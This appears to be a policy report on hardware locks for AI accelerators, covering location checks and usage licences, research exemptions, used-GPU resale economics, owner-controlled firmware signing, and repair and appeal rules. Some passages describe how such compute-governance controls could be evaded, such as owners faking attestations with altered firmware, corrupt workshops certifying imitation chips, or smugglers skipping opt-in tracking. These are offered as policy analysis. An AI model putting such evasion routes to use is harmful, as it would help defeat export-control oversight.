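In October 2024 the Copyright Office refused a different exemption, for research into whether AI systems are trustworthy. Researchers wanted to study biased, sexually explicit or copyright-infringing outputs from generative AI, and argued that Section 1201 stopped them from bypassing safeguards such as account checks. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, the Commerce Department agency that advises on these exemptions, supported them. It doubted that Section 1201 covered most of the work but believed researchers who described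 the law's "chilling effect". The Register of Copyrights concluded that the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control over online platforms, so an exemption would not help. Suzy Wilson of the Copyright Office told IPWatchdog that the decision was not a judgement on the policy behind the research.

This decision doesn't narrow the exemption for someone studying a chip they own. But its reasoning would apply to an owner whose chip had run out of licences, because permission to break a lock doesn't oblige a regulator to issue a new licence.

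Researchers have also failed to get Section 1201 struck down. Matthew Green, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, and the inventor Andrew Huang sued the Justice Department in 2016. Green, who has found flaws in car anti-theft systems and Apple's iMessage, alleged that fear of liability had made him decline to investigate some devices. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which represented them, argued that the law impeded scientific research and violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

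The federal appeals court in Washington rejected the challenge in August 2024. Pillard (2024), in *Matthew Green v. DOJ*, wrote for the court that breaking a digital lock is conduct rather than speech, and that the law has many legitimate uses, such as stopping people from hacking into a music service to avoid paying. The court therefore refused to strike down the whole law just because some applications of it might be unconstitutional. It also rejected the argument that the exemption system amounts to censorship.

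The court did not decide whether the Constitution protects research like Green's. He had dropped that part of the case after the Librarian of Congress granted a broader security-research exemption in 2018. The lower court had found that selling his planned academic book would not violate the ban on distributing tools. Researchers can therefore publish their findings with some confidence, but sharing software that breaks a lock is riskier.

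Green's experience is evidence that the law can discourage research, though it is one person's allegation and no court tested it at trial. It also shows that an exemption can largely fix the problem. But the exemption needs renewing every three years, and many accelerators will run for longer than that.

### Why supporters of a lock need independent study

A government that relies on a lock needs to know whether it works, and the company that designed it has a reason to say it does. In 1994, Matt Blaze found a flaw in the Clipper Chip. His finding was useful to the chip's supporters as well as its critics, since officials might otherwise have relied on access they didn't have. Owners who dislike a lock need much the same research to find out whether it blocks lawful work or gives an outsider hidden access.

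The dispute over whether Nvidia's H20 had hidden features shows why independent examination is useful. China's regulator did not describe any test of the chip, and Chinese buyers had little reason to trust Nvidia's denial. A published examination by a laboratory independent of Nvidia and the regulator would have been more persuasive, although it could not have proved that the chip had no hidden features.

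Publishing a flaw can also help smugglers. A maker can usually fix firmware with an update, but it can't repair a mistake in the circuits of chips it has already sold. This is a good reason to let outsiders study embedded off-switches before manufacture, when the maker can fix a flaw by changing the design instead of replacing thousands of chips. The risk of helping smugglers is a weak argument for forbidding study afterwards, since a foreign intelligence agency would look for the same flaw and keep it secret.

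### Size limits, export-only locks and research permits

Supporters of governance locks can reply that most researchers would never have to deal with one. The Chip Security Act applies only to exported chips and wouldn't stop any chip from running a computation. A stricter law could exempt small owners, and there is a strong argument for doing so, since a laboratory with eight chips would need almost 300 years to match Meta's training run.

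Exempting systems below a size limit would help AI groups with their own servers, but many academics share a national supercomputer. Britain's Isambard-AI has 5,448 Nvidia chips, each with a GPU similar to an H100. Running continuously, it could supply the 864,000 chip-days of Meta's run in about 159 days, so a limit high enough to exempt it would also exempt some dangerous training runs. A better rule might license the whole machine and leave its operator to check unusually large projects. The operator has the staff to handle renewals, and a student running a small experiment would probably never notice the licence.

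Size limits would help systems and security researchers much less. The exempt chips would probably come from the same production line as the others and contain the same signed firmware, with an unlimited licence instead of a short one. Their owners could run any program but still couldn't change the firmware or open a sealed module.

Research permits could fill that gap. Apple already lends selected security researchers special iPhones with some protections removed. A chipmaker could supply universities with a few hundred accelerators that accept unsigned firmware and have no tamper response. Even if smugglers stole all of them, they would gain very little computing power compared with that of the hundreds of thousands of chips they may already have smuggled.

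The main risk is that whoever grants the permits could favour friendly researchers or delay embarrassing results. Nouveau's volunteers might not have qualified, since many had no university or company backing them. A law could reduce these risks by having a body independent of the chipmaker judge applicants on the quality of their work, and by setting a deadline after which they may publish. Google's security researchers normally give a maker 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish the details. A flaw in a chip's circuits might justify a longer delay, but not an indefinite one, which would leave buyers relying on a lock that the maker knew was broken.

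## Effects on resellers and the second-hand market

A university with a small budget can add computing power by buying used accelerators, and research permits would supply only a few hundred chips. A lock that interferes with resale would therefore affect the university, even if the lock never hindered the first owner's use of the chip. The first owner would also lose money, because part of a new chip's value is its resale price.

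### Who buys and sells used accelerators

The largest cloud companies sell their older chips at a discount to smaller ones, according to the trade site Hashrate Index. Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *DumpsterCluster*, put a chip's usual working life in a commercial data centre at about three years, roughly the length of the warranty. In July 2026 Compute Exchange opened a marketplace for used H100s and for A100s, the previous generation. It had received requests ranging from hundreds to tens of thousands of chips, according to SiliconANGLE's *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs* (2026). *GPU Resale vs Rental* (2026), by Barkr, a firm that values collateral for lenders, lists universities, regional cloud providers and companies running finished AI models as the main buyers of A100s.

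People also buy much older chips. Cao and colleagues built a cluster of 128 second-hand V100s, which are two generations older than the H100, and ran language models on it for a year. The cluster cost about $32,000 in 2024. The same parts would have cost $22,000 in March 2026, when a new server with eight B200s cost about $600,000. The old chips used far more electricity for the same work, so they save money only where power is cheap.

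Prices differ widely between sources. The 2025 figures below come from Introl's *Secondary GPU Markets*, a vendor's guide.

| Chip | 2025, Introl | Early 2026, Cao and colleagues | Early 2026, Barkr |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100, 40 GB of memory | $8,000–12,000 | $1,900 | not given |
| A100, 80 GB or unspecified | $12,000–18,000 | $5,800 | $10,000–15,000 |
| H100 | not given | $18,500 | $25,000–30,000 |

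Barkr sells valuations to lenders, so it benefits if people regard chips as sound collateral. Cao and colleagues took some of their prices from eBay, where a bare module that fits only a special server board may sell cheaply. A working chip in good condition probably sells for a price between Barkr's and theirs.

The sources seem to disagree about how chips lose value. Barkr finds that a GPU loses 30% to 40% of its list price in the first year and then holds its value for two to four years. Cao and colleagues find that the loss speeds up with age, and that the 40 GB A100 had fallen 84% from its launch price by March 2026, but their price data begin three or four years after launch. Both could be right if a chip loses value quickly at first, levels off, and then falls steeply when cloud companies retire that model in bulk.

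### Resale value in accounts, leases and loans

Depreciation spreads the cost of a chip over its expected life. A $30,000 chip with no resale value costs $5,000 a year over six years but $10,000 a year over three. According to Barkr, Amazon, Microsoft and Google adopted an expected life of six years, and Meta adopted five and a half. Amazon's cut to five years for some of its servers reduced its net income for the first nine months of 2025 by $677 million.

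In Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans*, written in late 2025, Mihir Kshirsagar doubts that the used market can support such long lives. He points out that a used H100 is useful only to someone with power, cooling and skilled staff, so the possible buyers are largely the same companies as the sellers. He also cites hourly rents for an H100, which had fallen from more than $8 to about $2.10. Rents then recovered. By spring 2026 customers had booked all the capacity due to open before August or September, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. Kshirsagar's pessimism was therefore premature, although he could still be right if there is a glut of new chips.

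Lenders care about resale because they may have to take the chips if a borrower stops paying. In August 2026 NVIDIA (2026) announced a plan with six financial firms to raise more than $500 billion for AI computing. Jensen Huang promoted the company's chips as "fungible and transferable across customers and operators". Gulf Times' *Nvidia's bet that its chips can finance the AI boom* (2026), a Reuters report, found lenders more cautious. Nvidia had said that in some deals it might guarantee no more than 25% of the chips' residual value (their value at the end of the deal), and some lenders wanted a larger guarantee.

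The plan is modeled on aircraft leasing, in which a lender can repossess a plane from a failing airline and place it with another. The comparison works only if the next operator can use the repossessed hardware.

### One chip through a resale

Suppose a regional cloud company sells an H100 to a broker, who tests it and sells it to a university. Today the main concerns in such a sale are the chip's condition and export rules. The server's CPU may be harder to sell if Platform Secure Boot has tied it to one brand of motherboard.

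Under Petrie's firmware design, a broker reselling a chip to a university would need a usage licence just to run a stress test. The broker would have to apply as an owner, although it never meant to use the chip, and the university would then have to apply again. Skipping the test would be expensive. Hashrate Index reports that refurbished H100s, which have been tested and certified, sell for 15 to 25 percentage points more than those sold simply as used.

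A registered location is less of an obstacle to resale if the chip is only tracked, because a tracked chip keeps working wherever it goes, while a chip locked to its location would stop working when moved. But if a cloud company sells a tracked chip to a university and the record still gives the company's address, the chip appears to be in the wrong place when the university switches it on. Investigators then waste time on a false lead, and the university may have to prove that it bought the chip honestly.

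The broker may also need a release, in which the cloud company confirms that it has given up the chip. Sellers will usually provide one because they want to be paid. Problems are still likely in a sale of several thousand chips, particularly if someone mistypes a serial number or the only employee with the password has left.

Bankruptcy makes this worse, because the people who could sign the release may have lost their jobs. McNulty (2026), in *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth*, describes a $5 billion loan to Elon Musk's xAI. If xAI defaults, its lenders may take over a cluster of 200,000 GPUs near Memphis and rent it to other AI companies until they recover their money. If the licences were tied to xAI, nobody could run the machines until the regulator approved the new operator. At $2.10 an hour for each chip, every day of delay would cost the lenders about $10 million in rent.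 Lenders of this size would surely negotiate in advance for the right to transfer the licences, but a liquidator selling a small company's two servers might find out about the problem only after the sale.

Finally, if the maker runs the transfer system and closes it for old models, the current owner can keep using the chip but can't pass it on. Barkr reports that Microsoft rented out V100s for about seven and a half years, and Cao and colleagues bought theirs cheaply after other data centres had discarded them. Old chips go to the buyers with the least money, and by then the maker has little reason to keep the transfer system open for those models.

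### What a doubtful transfer does to the price

A simple formula shows how much these obstacles matter:

expected value = q(P − c) + (1 − q)S

A chip that would sell for $20,000 without a lock is worth less if permission to use it might not pass to the buyer. If the permission has an 80% chance of passing to the buyer, arranging the transfer costs $1,000, and the chip's scrap value is $1,000 if the transfer fails, then the chip is worth 0.8 × $19,000 + 0.2 × $1,000 = $15,400, which is 23% less than without the lock. If the chance is only 50%, the chip is worth $10,000.

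The next table uses the 2026 prices from Cao and colleagues. As in the example, the transfer cost is $1,000 and the scrap value is 5% of the price.

| Chip | Price without a lock | Value at q = 0.8 | Value at q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | $18,500 | $14,185 (23% less) | $9,213 (50% less) |
| A100 | $5,800 | $3,898 (33% less) | $2,545 (56% less) |
| A100, 40 GB | $1,900 | $739 (61% less) | $498 (74% less) |

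The cheapest chips lose the largest share of their value because the paperwork costs as much for an old chip as for a new one. A V100, which sells for about $60, would not be worth transferring. A regulator could avoid much of this harm by charging nothing for old models and letting sellers transfer them in batches.

Barkr's early data suggest that servers with eight GPUs sell about four times faster than single cards. If each chip in such a server had an independent 97% chance of transferring, all eight would transfer only 78% of the time. In practice, failures would tend to occur together, because a single seller would release either all eight chips or none.

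Doubt about whether a chip can be transferred to a new owner would also raise the cost of leasing a new one. Suppose a leasing company buys a chip for $30,000 and expects to sell it for $20,000 after three years. It must recover $10,000 from its customer, or $278 a month before interest. If the lock cuts the expected resale price to $15,400, the monthly charge rises to $406. The customer would pay 46% more even if the chip never stopped working during the lease.

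The formula assumes that the buyer pays the transfer cost only when the transfer succeeds. It also holds P fixed, although the price of transferable chips could rise if many others became scrap. Finally, it treats every chip as equally likely to be blocked. If buyers could check a chip's status before paying, a transferable chip would sell for nearly its full price and only a blocked one would sell for scrap. Without such a check, buyers would discount every chip, and honest sellers might withdraw from the market. The economist George Akerlof described this problem for used cars in 1970.

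### What happened with Apple's Activation Lock

Nobody has measured q for accelerators, because none has a transfer lock. The closest evidence comes from Activation Lock, an anti-theft feature Apple introduced in 2013, which requires a phone's next user to enter the previous owner's password. If the owner forgets to turn the lock off before giving the phone away, the phone is useful to the recipient for little more than spare parts.

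The best counts of locked phones come from the Wireless Alliance, a Colorado recycler that collects donated phones. CoPIRG Foundation's *Locked Out*, a 2019 report by a consumer group, says the company had received more than 66,000 reusable but locked iPhones since 2015 and scrapped them. A quarter of the iPhones it received in 2018 were locked. Vice's *Why Tens of Thousands of Perfectly Good, Donated iPhones Are Shredded* repeats the 66,000 figure but also reports 33,000 locked phones among 333,519 reusable iPhones, or about 10%. The article doesn't explain why the two totals differ.

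Later figures are higher. The founder of the Wireless Alliance said in late 2019 that the company was receiving 4,000 to 6,000 locked iPhones a month, according to iFixit's *Apple's Activation Lock Will Make It Very Difficult to Refurbish Macs*. Resource Recycling (2024) quotes a letter in which refurbishers told the Federal Communications Commission that such locks made "millions" of donated or handed-down phones unusable. The letter's example is again the Wireless Alliance, so the national figure is much less certain than the company's.

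Most of these phones were probably not stolen. The Wireless Alliance surveyed a random selection of devices and found that more than 90% had never been reported lost or stolen. Some victims don't report a theft, so the true share of honest donations was somewhat lower.

If between 10% and 25% of used accelerators arrived locked, q would be between 0.75 and 0.9, and the $20,000 chip in the example would be worth between $14,500 and $17,200. The locked share should be smaller in ordinary sales, because a chip's seller stands to lose thousands of dollars and the buyer can withhold payment until the release arrives. Someone who drops a phone in a donation box gains nothing by unlocking it, so the phone figures are a better guide to liquidations, donations and equipment that has passed through several brokers.

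Activation Lock seems to have reduced theft. In February 2015, officials announced that iPhone thefts had fallen by 40% in San Francisco and 25% in New York in the year after Apple introduced it, while smartphone thefts in London had halved. These figures only compare thefts before and after, so other changes in policing or crime may explain part of the fall. Some thieves may also have switched to other phones. Vice adds that the lock created an underground trade in tricking owners into revealing their passwords.

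The lock could have protected owners without causing so many phones to be scrapped. CoPIRG Foundation proposed that certified recyclers send Apple the identification numbers of donated phones, and that Apple unlock any phone that nobody had reported missing within 30 days. Alternatively, Apple could ask the previous owner to confirm the donation. Vice notes that Apple was able to unlock phones remotely but had not acted on the recyclers' requests.

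The same procedure could work for accelerators. If a seller had gone bankrupt or failed to answer, the register could release the chip after 30 days unless somebody had reported it stolen or smuggled. This would protect honest buyers, but a smuggler could exploit it if nobody had yet noticed that the chip was missing. The issuer might therefore need proof of the chip's location before releasing it.

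### Why a maker may gain from weak resale

Used goods compete with a manufacturer's new products, but buyers will also pay more for something they can sell later. A lock that weakens resale would therefore reduce what the manufacturer earns on each new chip but might increase the number it sells.

Suppose a chip costs $9,000 to make and sells for $30,000, and its buyer expects to resell it for $20,000. If a lock cuts the resale value to $15,400, the buyer may pay only $25,400 for a new one. The maker then earns $4,600 less on each chip it would have sold anyway, but earns $16,400 on each additional sale. Its profit rises if the lock leads to more than about 28 additional sales for every 100 chips it would have sold anyway. Some universities that wanted a used chip would buy a new one, while others would rent or go without.

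Jin, Yang and Zhu (2023) model a similar trade-off for repair in *Right to Repair*. A single manufacturer sells a product that lasts at most two periods. The product may break after the first, and its owner can then throw it away, pay the manufacturer to repair it or have it repaired independently. Owners can also sell used products to each other. The paper models a repair law as a fall in the cost of independent repair, and the manufacturer responds by changing its prices.

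The result depends on how much the product costs to make:

- **Low production cost.** The manufacturer would rather sell new products than see old ones repaired. When the law makes repair easier, it cuts the price of new products, which pushes down used prices until repair is hardly worthwhile. Buyers gain, though more production harms the environment.
- **Intermediate production cost.** The manufacturer cuts its price at first. Once independent repair becomes cheap enough, it gives up discouraging repair, offers it free and charges more for the longer-lasting product. Buyers gain at first and then lose some or all of that gain.
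- **High production cost.** The manufacturer already repairs products free of charge because it wants them to last, so the law changes nothing.

In the model, at an intermediate cost, a sharp fall in the price of repair can leave the manufacturer, the buyers and the environment all worse off. A repair right therefore may not always help buyers, but the model doesn't estimate how often real markets fit this case.

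Accelerators look closest to the model's low-cost case, in which a repair right helps buyers, because Nvidia has recently kept more than 70 cents of each dollar of revenue after production costs. But the manufacturer in the model can make as many new products as it likes, whereas Nvidia depends on scarce factory capacity and might not cut prices to sell more. Nvidia also has competitors and releases a much better chip almost every year. The model covers the effects of cheaper repair, so it has little direct bearing on a lock that makes resale harder.

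Nvidia's financing plan gives it a reason to want a strong resale market. If lenders think a lock could leave them with chips that nobody is allowed to use, they will lend less or demand larger guarantees, and Nvidia would have to pay out on those guarantees if used prices fell. A maker that has no such plan, or that mostly rents out its chips, would have less to lose. Smith noticed that Nvidia's old mining limit could reduce competition from used gaming cards, so Nvidia may profit from weak resale of gaming cards and strong resale of AI chips.

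### The case for recording transfers

Buyers might pay more for a chip whose history they can check. The higher price of refurbished H100s is some evidence of this, although it also reflects testing and sometimes a warranty. In the example, if 95% of transfers succeeded, the price of a transferable chip would have to rise from $20,000 to $22,000 to make up for the lock, and a 10% rise is plausible. If only 80% succeeded, the price would have to rise 29%, which is much harder to believe. Supporters of a lock therefore have a strong reason to make transfers reliable.

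Lenders already want some of the same information. Barkr reports that more sophisticated loans require remote readings confirming that the GPUs are working. A register that also recorded who owned each chip and who had lent against it could stop a borrower from pledging the same chips twice.

A register might also open foreign markets. Export controls have removed China as a lawful buyer of advanced used chips, so Barkr says lenders should lower their estimates of what they could recover in a forced sale. Sales to other countries suffer when officials fear diversion. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* argues that location checks would let the United States expand exports to trusted partners, because officials would no longer have to choose between blocking a whole region and tolerating smuggling. Resellers would gain only if the government relaxed its controls,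 which the Act itself doesn't require.

Smuggling is the main reason to record transfers. Ferreira (2026), in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*, reports prices of up to $3.4 million for a server, five to six times the American price. A reseller could make more than $2.7 million on one server, before paying middlemen and shippers. Resellers have an incentive to smuggle old chips too. Prices for servers with five-year-old A100s tripled on China's black market, to as much as $82,000, according to James (2026), in *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*. If nobody records who bought a used server, investigators who find it in Shenzhen can trace it only to its first owner, who may have sold it honestly years earlier.

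Yonadav Shavit, a computer scientist, proposed in 2023 that governments monitor the chip supply chain so that nobody could secretly build up a large stock. For export controls, CSET recommends a narrower system in which a single body, which could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party, would be responsible for knowing where each chip is supposed to be, even after several sales. To avoid conflicts of interest, CSET would have a third party certified by BIS run the servers that check locations. That would suit resellers better than a register run by Nvidia, whose new chips compete with their used ones.

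Such a register could be a notice system or a permission system. Under a notice system, the seller and buyer report the sale, and the chip keeps running even if they report it late. They might be fined for the delay, but q would stay close to 1. Under a permission system, the chip stops until somebody approves the new owner, and every delay or mistake in the register lowers the chip's price.

The notice system is somewhat less secure than a permission system, because only a permission system could disable a chip that had already reached a smuggler's customer. The difference is much smaller for sales within the United States, where a buyer needs no export licence and a record would still help investigators if the chip later went missing. Sales to restricted countries already need the government's approval, so a lock that enforced this requirement would add little burden for an honest reseller,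 as long as approval reliably unlocked the chip.

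## Chip designs and rules that leave powers with the owner

A register that only records sales would leave owners free to resell their chips. Designers and legislators could protect the owner's other powers, but most of these protections would weaken enforcement somewhat. The effect depends on the rule. A government that only wants to know where a chip is can leave the owner far more freedom than one that wants to control what the chip computes.

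### Owner override

Owner override is a design that lets only the owner set aside a device's restrictions. It comes from a dispute about personal computers. In the early 2000s, Microsoft and a consortium of hardware companies planned to build security features called "trusted computing" into PCs. One of these features, remote attestation, would let someone else, such as a bank, check what software a computer was running.

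Seth Schoen, staff technologist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, thought most of the plan would make computers safer but objected to attestation because an owner could refuse to send an attestation but could not send a false one. In *Trusted Computing*, Schoen (2003) warned that websites could then turn away anyone who used the wrong browser. At the time, customers of banks that insisted on Internet Explorer set their browsers to identify themselves as Internet Explorer.

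Schoen's *Give TCPA an Owner Override* proposed letting an owner who was physically at the machine make the chip sign a record of any software the owner chose, even if the record was false. A virus couldn't do this, so the signed record would still reveal changes made without the owner's knowledge. An employer could still check its staff's computers, because the employer owns them. Schoen accepted that the override would rule out some uses, such as preventing cheating in online games.

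*EFF Report on Trusted Computing* (2003), an unsigned reply, compared this to improving cryptographic certificates by letting anyone forge them, and argued that it would make more sense to drop attestation altogether. That goes a little too far, since a university could still use attestation to check whether an intruder had altered its own server in a distant data centre. But the objection is right about anyone who distrusts the owner, which for AI accelerators includes customers as well as governments. A hospital that rents GPUs to process patient records wants an attestation so that it doesn't have to trust the cloud company that owns them. A company that could falsify the attestation would probably lose the hospital's business.

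An override would weaken location checks very little. Schoen's version lets the owner misreport the chip's software but not its identity. In a well-designed ping check, the chip signs a random number with its secret key, and the reply time limits how far away the chip can be, whatever software it claims to run. If software can't read the key, a chip in Shenzhen can't answer a server in Kuala Lumpur as quickly as a chip in Kuala Lumpur could.

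Limits on use are more vulnerable to an owner override. If a regulator relies on attestation to confirm that a chip's licence meter is running, an owner who can install altered firmware could remove the meter and still report that it was running. Requiring someone to be physically present to install the firmware would barely slow this down. A technician who needed five minutes for each eight-chip server could alter 10,000 chips in about 104 hours.

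Bechtold (2003), in *Owner Override*, suggested keeping attestations truthful but restricting what the recipient may do with them. A service could refuse a computer for security reasons but not to shut out a competitor's equally secure program. A similar law for accelerators could let the government use attestations to find diverted chips, but forbid a maker from rejecting a chip because an independent repairer had worked on it. This would not weaken enforcement. Bechtold acknowledged that companies can present commercial motives as security concerns, so somebody would have to check their reasons.

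### Chips that need two signatures

Another approach gives the owner a say in which firmware the chip runs. Palmer, Visegrady and Osborne (2018) wrote *Ownership and Control of Firmware in Open Compute Project Devices* at IBM for the Open Compute Project, through which companies share designs for data-centre hardware. They define a device's firmware owner as whoever controls what firmware it accepts, even if someone else bought the device. By this definition, Nvidia is still the firmware owner of an H100 after selling it.

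Caliptra, an open-source security block for data-centre chips, gives the owner some of this control. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025) names AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia as its founding companies and lists GPUs among its intended uses. The specification requires both the maker and the owner to sign the block's firmware. A chip can store a fingerprint of the owner's public key in its fuses, and the block then refuses any firmware without that owner's signature.

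If an accelerator's main firmware worked the same way, a university that owned the chip could refuse an update that added a lock. But it couldn't install its own fix for a fault, because the fix would also need the maker's signature.

OpenTitan, an open-source design for a separate security chip, divides the firmware between the maker and the owner. The maker signs an early stage of the start-up software, and the owner signs the code that runs after it, so the owner can write new code without asking the maker. An accelerator built this way could keep the code for location replies or licence metering in the maker's part and the code for fans and clock speed in the owner's part. The volunteers behind Nouveau, an open-source driver for Nvidia cards, could then have run Maxwell cards at full speed without bypassing any lock. The maker might fairly refuse warranty claims for chips that an owner's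 code had overheated, but giving owners this control would weaken enforcement little if the hardware kept the two parts well separated.

A veto over updates would weaken enforcement more, because a government couldn't add a restriction to a chip whose owner refused it, and a smuggler would always refuse. But if usage licences required the latest firmware, the veto would be almost worthless to honest owners. A maker could publish security fixes separately from new restrictions, and the law could bar licences from requiring anything beyond the fixes. Honest owners could then refuse new restrictions without losing their licences, but those restrictions would reach only chips made later or chips whose owners agreed.

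### How ownership passes to a buyer

An owner's key that was permanently burned into a chip would make the chip hard to resell, as CHIPS Alliance's *Device Ownership Transfer* points out. Hillier and Zhang, both of Nvidia, drafted an Open Compute specification that avoids this:

1. A new device has no owner's key and checks only the maker's signature, if the maker uses one.
2. The buyer installs a public key, and the device then accepts only firmware that the buyer has signed as well. The device forgets this key when it loses power.
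3. A buyer who wants the key to last adds a second key, which locks the first in place.
4. To sell the device, the owner signs a challenge from it with the private half of the second key. This removes the lock, and after a restart the device is ready for another owner.

The maker takes no part in an ordinary sale, and the seller doesn't need to know who the next owner will be. A broker could therefore buy a batch of unlocked chips, test them and find customers later. The specification also lets the owner set the minimum firmware version. This setting returns to the maker's baseline when the device changes hands, so a buyer would not be stuck with the previous owner's choice. The baseline could still prevent a return to very old firmware.

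Whoever reaches an unlocked device first can claim it, including a thief. In OpenTitan's safer option, the seller names the buyer's public key and the chip accepts no other new owner. The seller's configuration stays in place until the buyer's firmware has started successfully, so a failed transfer doesn't leave the chip useless.

Protecting owners from the maker can make a chip harder to resell if its keys are lost. Under OpenTitan's *Ownership Transfer*, the maker can't unlock a chip that its owner has left locked. This stops the maker from taking control, but a bankrupt cloud company's chips might be unsellable if nobody could find its keys. Hillier and Zhang's design lets the maker reset a device that comes in for repair. Makers can also let owners turn this reset off, but then nobody may be able to unlock the device. Most owners of a $20,000 accelerator would probably keep the reset,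 especially if the law made the maker demand proof of ownership first.

Published specifications don't guarantee unrestricted resale. OpenTitan allows a version of its chip with ownership transfer disabled, and it lets a maker or earlier owner attach some restrictions that later transfers can't remove. CHIPS Alliance is still adding ownership transfer to Caliptra.

None of these systems checks whether a sale is legal, so a smuggler could complete a transfer as easily as anyone else. They could still help a government that only wants notice of sales. Caliptra includes the owner's key in its attestations, so a location server could detect that the key had changed and request a record of the sale while the chip kept running.

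### Location software that the owner installs

In December 2025, NVIDIA described its new monitoring service as opt-in, open-source software that customers would install themselves and that could not change a GPU's settings. The Standard reported that the software would estimate a chip's location from the delay in reaching NVIDIA's servers, about as precisely as other internet services can. An owner who installs the software keeps full control of the chip and can remove the software later. But because it is optional, a smuggler can leave it out, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* noted.

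Voluntary reports would still help investigators decide where to look. Suppose smugglers have diverted 1,000 of 100,000 exported chips, and 90% of the other 99,000 send reports while none of the diverted ones do. That leaves 10,900 chips that don't report. An inspector who picks a non-reporting chip at random has a 9% chance of finding a diverted one, compared with 1% if no chips report. However, owners who decline to report to protect their privacy would face many more inspections, which would put pressure on them to report.

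The calculation assumes that smugglers can't fake reports, which is doubtful for older chips. Nvidia has since released the service, Fleet Intelligence, for free on its Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. But attestation works only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin, so the service can't get signed proof from a Hopper chip such as the H100. Some foreign cloud companies must now use the software.

The Chip Security Act lets the Secretary of Commerce choose among audits, declarations and pings, but Congress could let the owner choose instead. A laboratory with an isolated cluster could then accept audits, while a cloud company could install the software for pings. Smugglers would prefer declarations, so these would have to remain limited to companies the Secretary considers reliable.

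### Open designs and flexible guarantees

In 2025, Petrie and three colleagues proposed flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, in which a second processor, sealed in with the AI chip, checks or enforces rules on the chip's work. The guarantees are flexible because the rules could change after manufacture. A country might use them, for example, to prove that a training run had stayed below an agreed size, without revealing the model. The designers want the whole system to be open source so that owners and rival governments can audit it.

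Openness alone would return very little control to owners. TiVo's digital video recorders ran Linux, and the company published its modified source code as Linux's licence required. But the recorders would only run versions that TiVo had signed, so customers could read and improve the software but couldn't run their improved versions on the machines they had bought. In 2007 the Free Software Foundation revised its main licence to require makers of consumer products to provide any keys needed to run modified software. Linux kept the old licence, and the new requirement doesn't cover equipment made only for businesses.

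Being able to read a restriction is still useful. A university could find out before buying whether a rule would block its work, and an owner appealing a mistake could point to the line that caused it. Security researchers could look for hidden reporting. But published code doesn't prove that a chip contains that code and nothing else. Schoen raised this problem in 2003, warning that security hardware could leak secrets through its attestations. An owner can compile the published firmware and compare it with what the chip reports, but checking the circuits requires taking sample chips apart and examining them under a microscope.

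Owners would regain some control if the chip's design limited what future rules could cover. The fixed circuits could, for instance, allow rules to apply only to jobs that use more than 1,000 chips at once. A laboratory with eight accelerators would then know that no update could stop its work. However, the government would lose the ability to respond if small clusters later proved dangerous, which is a serious drawback because AI training is quickly becoming more efficient. Requiring the owner's signature on every new rule would protect owners better, but it would let any owner block a rule they disliked.

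### Rules for repair

Lawmakers could protect repair without changing the chip. A rule modelled on the Deere order would make chipmakers offer owners and independent repairers the tools they give their own repair partners. Deere must share a new tool once more than half of its dealers have it, but a chipmaker may have only a few partners, so its duty should start when the first partner gets the tool. The law requiring the lock would also need a repair exception, because the Deere order yields to other laws and even to official guidance.

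Sealed enclosures need an additional rule, because opening one erases the chip's keys. According to Palmer and colleagues, IBM's 4767, a security card for servers, gets its first permanent keys only after IBM has sealed it inside its tamper-responding case, and IBM then signs a certificate for them. To restore erased keys, a repairer would have to do much the same after mending the board, by closing the enclosure, having the chip generate new keys and getting them certified.

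The European Union already licenses workshops for comparable work. Lorries must carry a tachograph, a sealed instrument that records how long the driver has been at the wheel. National authorities approve workshops to repair and reseal tachographs, and give the workshops smart cards that expire within a year. The workshops don't have to belong to the tachograph's maker. A chip regulator could approve any workshop that met a published standard, so that the chipmaker couldn't keep the work for its own partners.

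Dishonest workshops would be the main risk. Palmer and colleagues warn that someone certifying a device's first keys may not be able to tell real hardware from a software imitation. A corrupt workshop could certify an imitation that answered location checks from an approved building in Malaysia while the real chip ran in Shenzhen. The regulator could reduce this risk by limiting how many chips each workshop may certify, requiring a second signature, and inspecting some repaired chips. It should avoid cancelling all of a workshop's certificates at once, since that would punish customers who had done nothing wrong.

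### Rules for sale, expiry and appeal

A right to transfer would require the lock's issuer to approve a lawful sale within a fixed time, perhaps five working days, and would treat silence as approval. Liquidators and lenders would need the same right. The issuer could no longer stall a suspicious sale indefinitely, but it could still refuse one for a stated reason. Palmer and colleagues also describe reversible transfers, which let the previous owner take back control. A seller could keep that power until the payment cleared. The law should make it expire soon afterwards, because otherwise the seller could threaten to disable a chip that someone else had paid for.

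Export rules change, so it should be possible to lift the locks that enforce them. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December Senator Tim Scott approved adding three export-control bills to the annual defence bill. One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act is probably another, since Newsroom America listed it in November among three chip-security bills under consideration. If a lock enforced a temporary ban like this, it should end when the ban does, which would not weaken enforcement.

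Some locks are harder to end than others. With a usage licence in firmware, the issuer could publish a final, unlimited licence for each chip, or the maker could sign a firmware release without the check. Embedded off-switches require a licence for a new random number every time the chip powers on, so a final licence would work only until the next restart. The authoriser would have to run its service forever or publish its private key so that owners could sign their own licences. Each chip model would need its own key, because publishing a shared key would also unlock newer chips.

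Unlocking chips automatically when their maker ends support would protect owners from being abandoned, but it could also release chips still under export controls. The A100 came out in 2020, and smugglers still find buyers for it in China. While the export rule lasts, it would be better to require the maker to hand its keys and records to another institution before closing the service. The maker could pay for this in advance through a small charge on each chip.

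Owners would need a faster appeals process than export law now provides. American export regulations let people appeal to a senior Commerce Department official, but the original decision normally stays in force during the appeal. Federal law also excludes most export-control decisions from ordinary court review. An owner whose licence renewal was refused could therefore lose months of computing before anyone corrected a mistake. Congress could require written reasons, an independent reviewer and temporary licences during the appeal, including for foreign owners.

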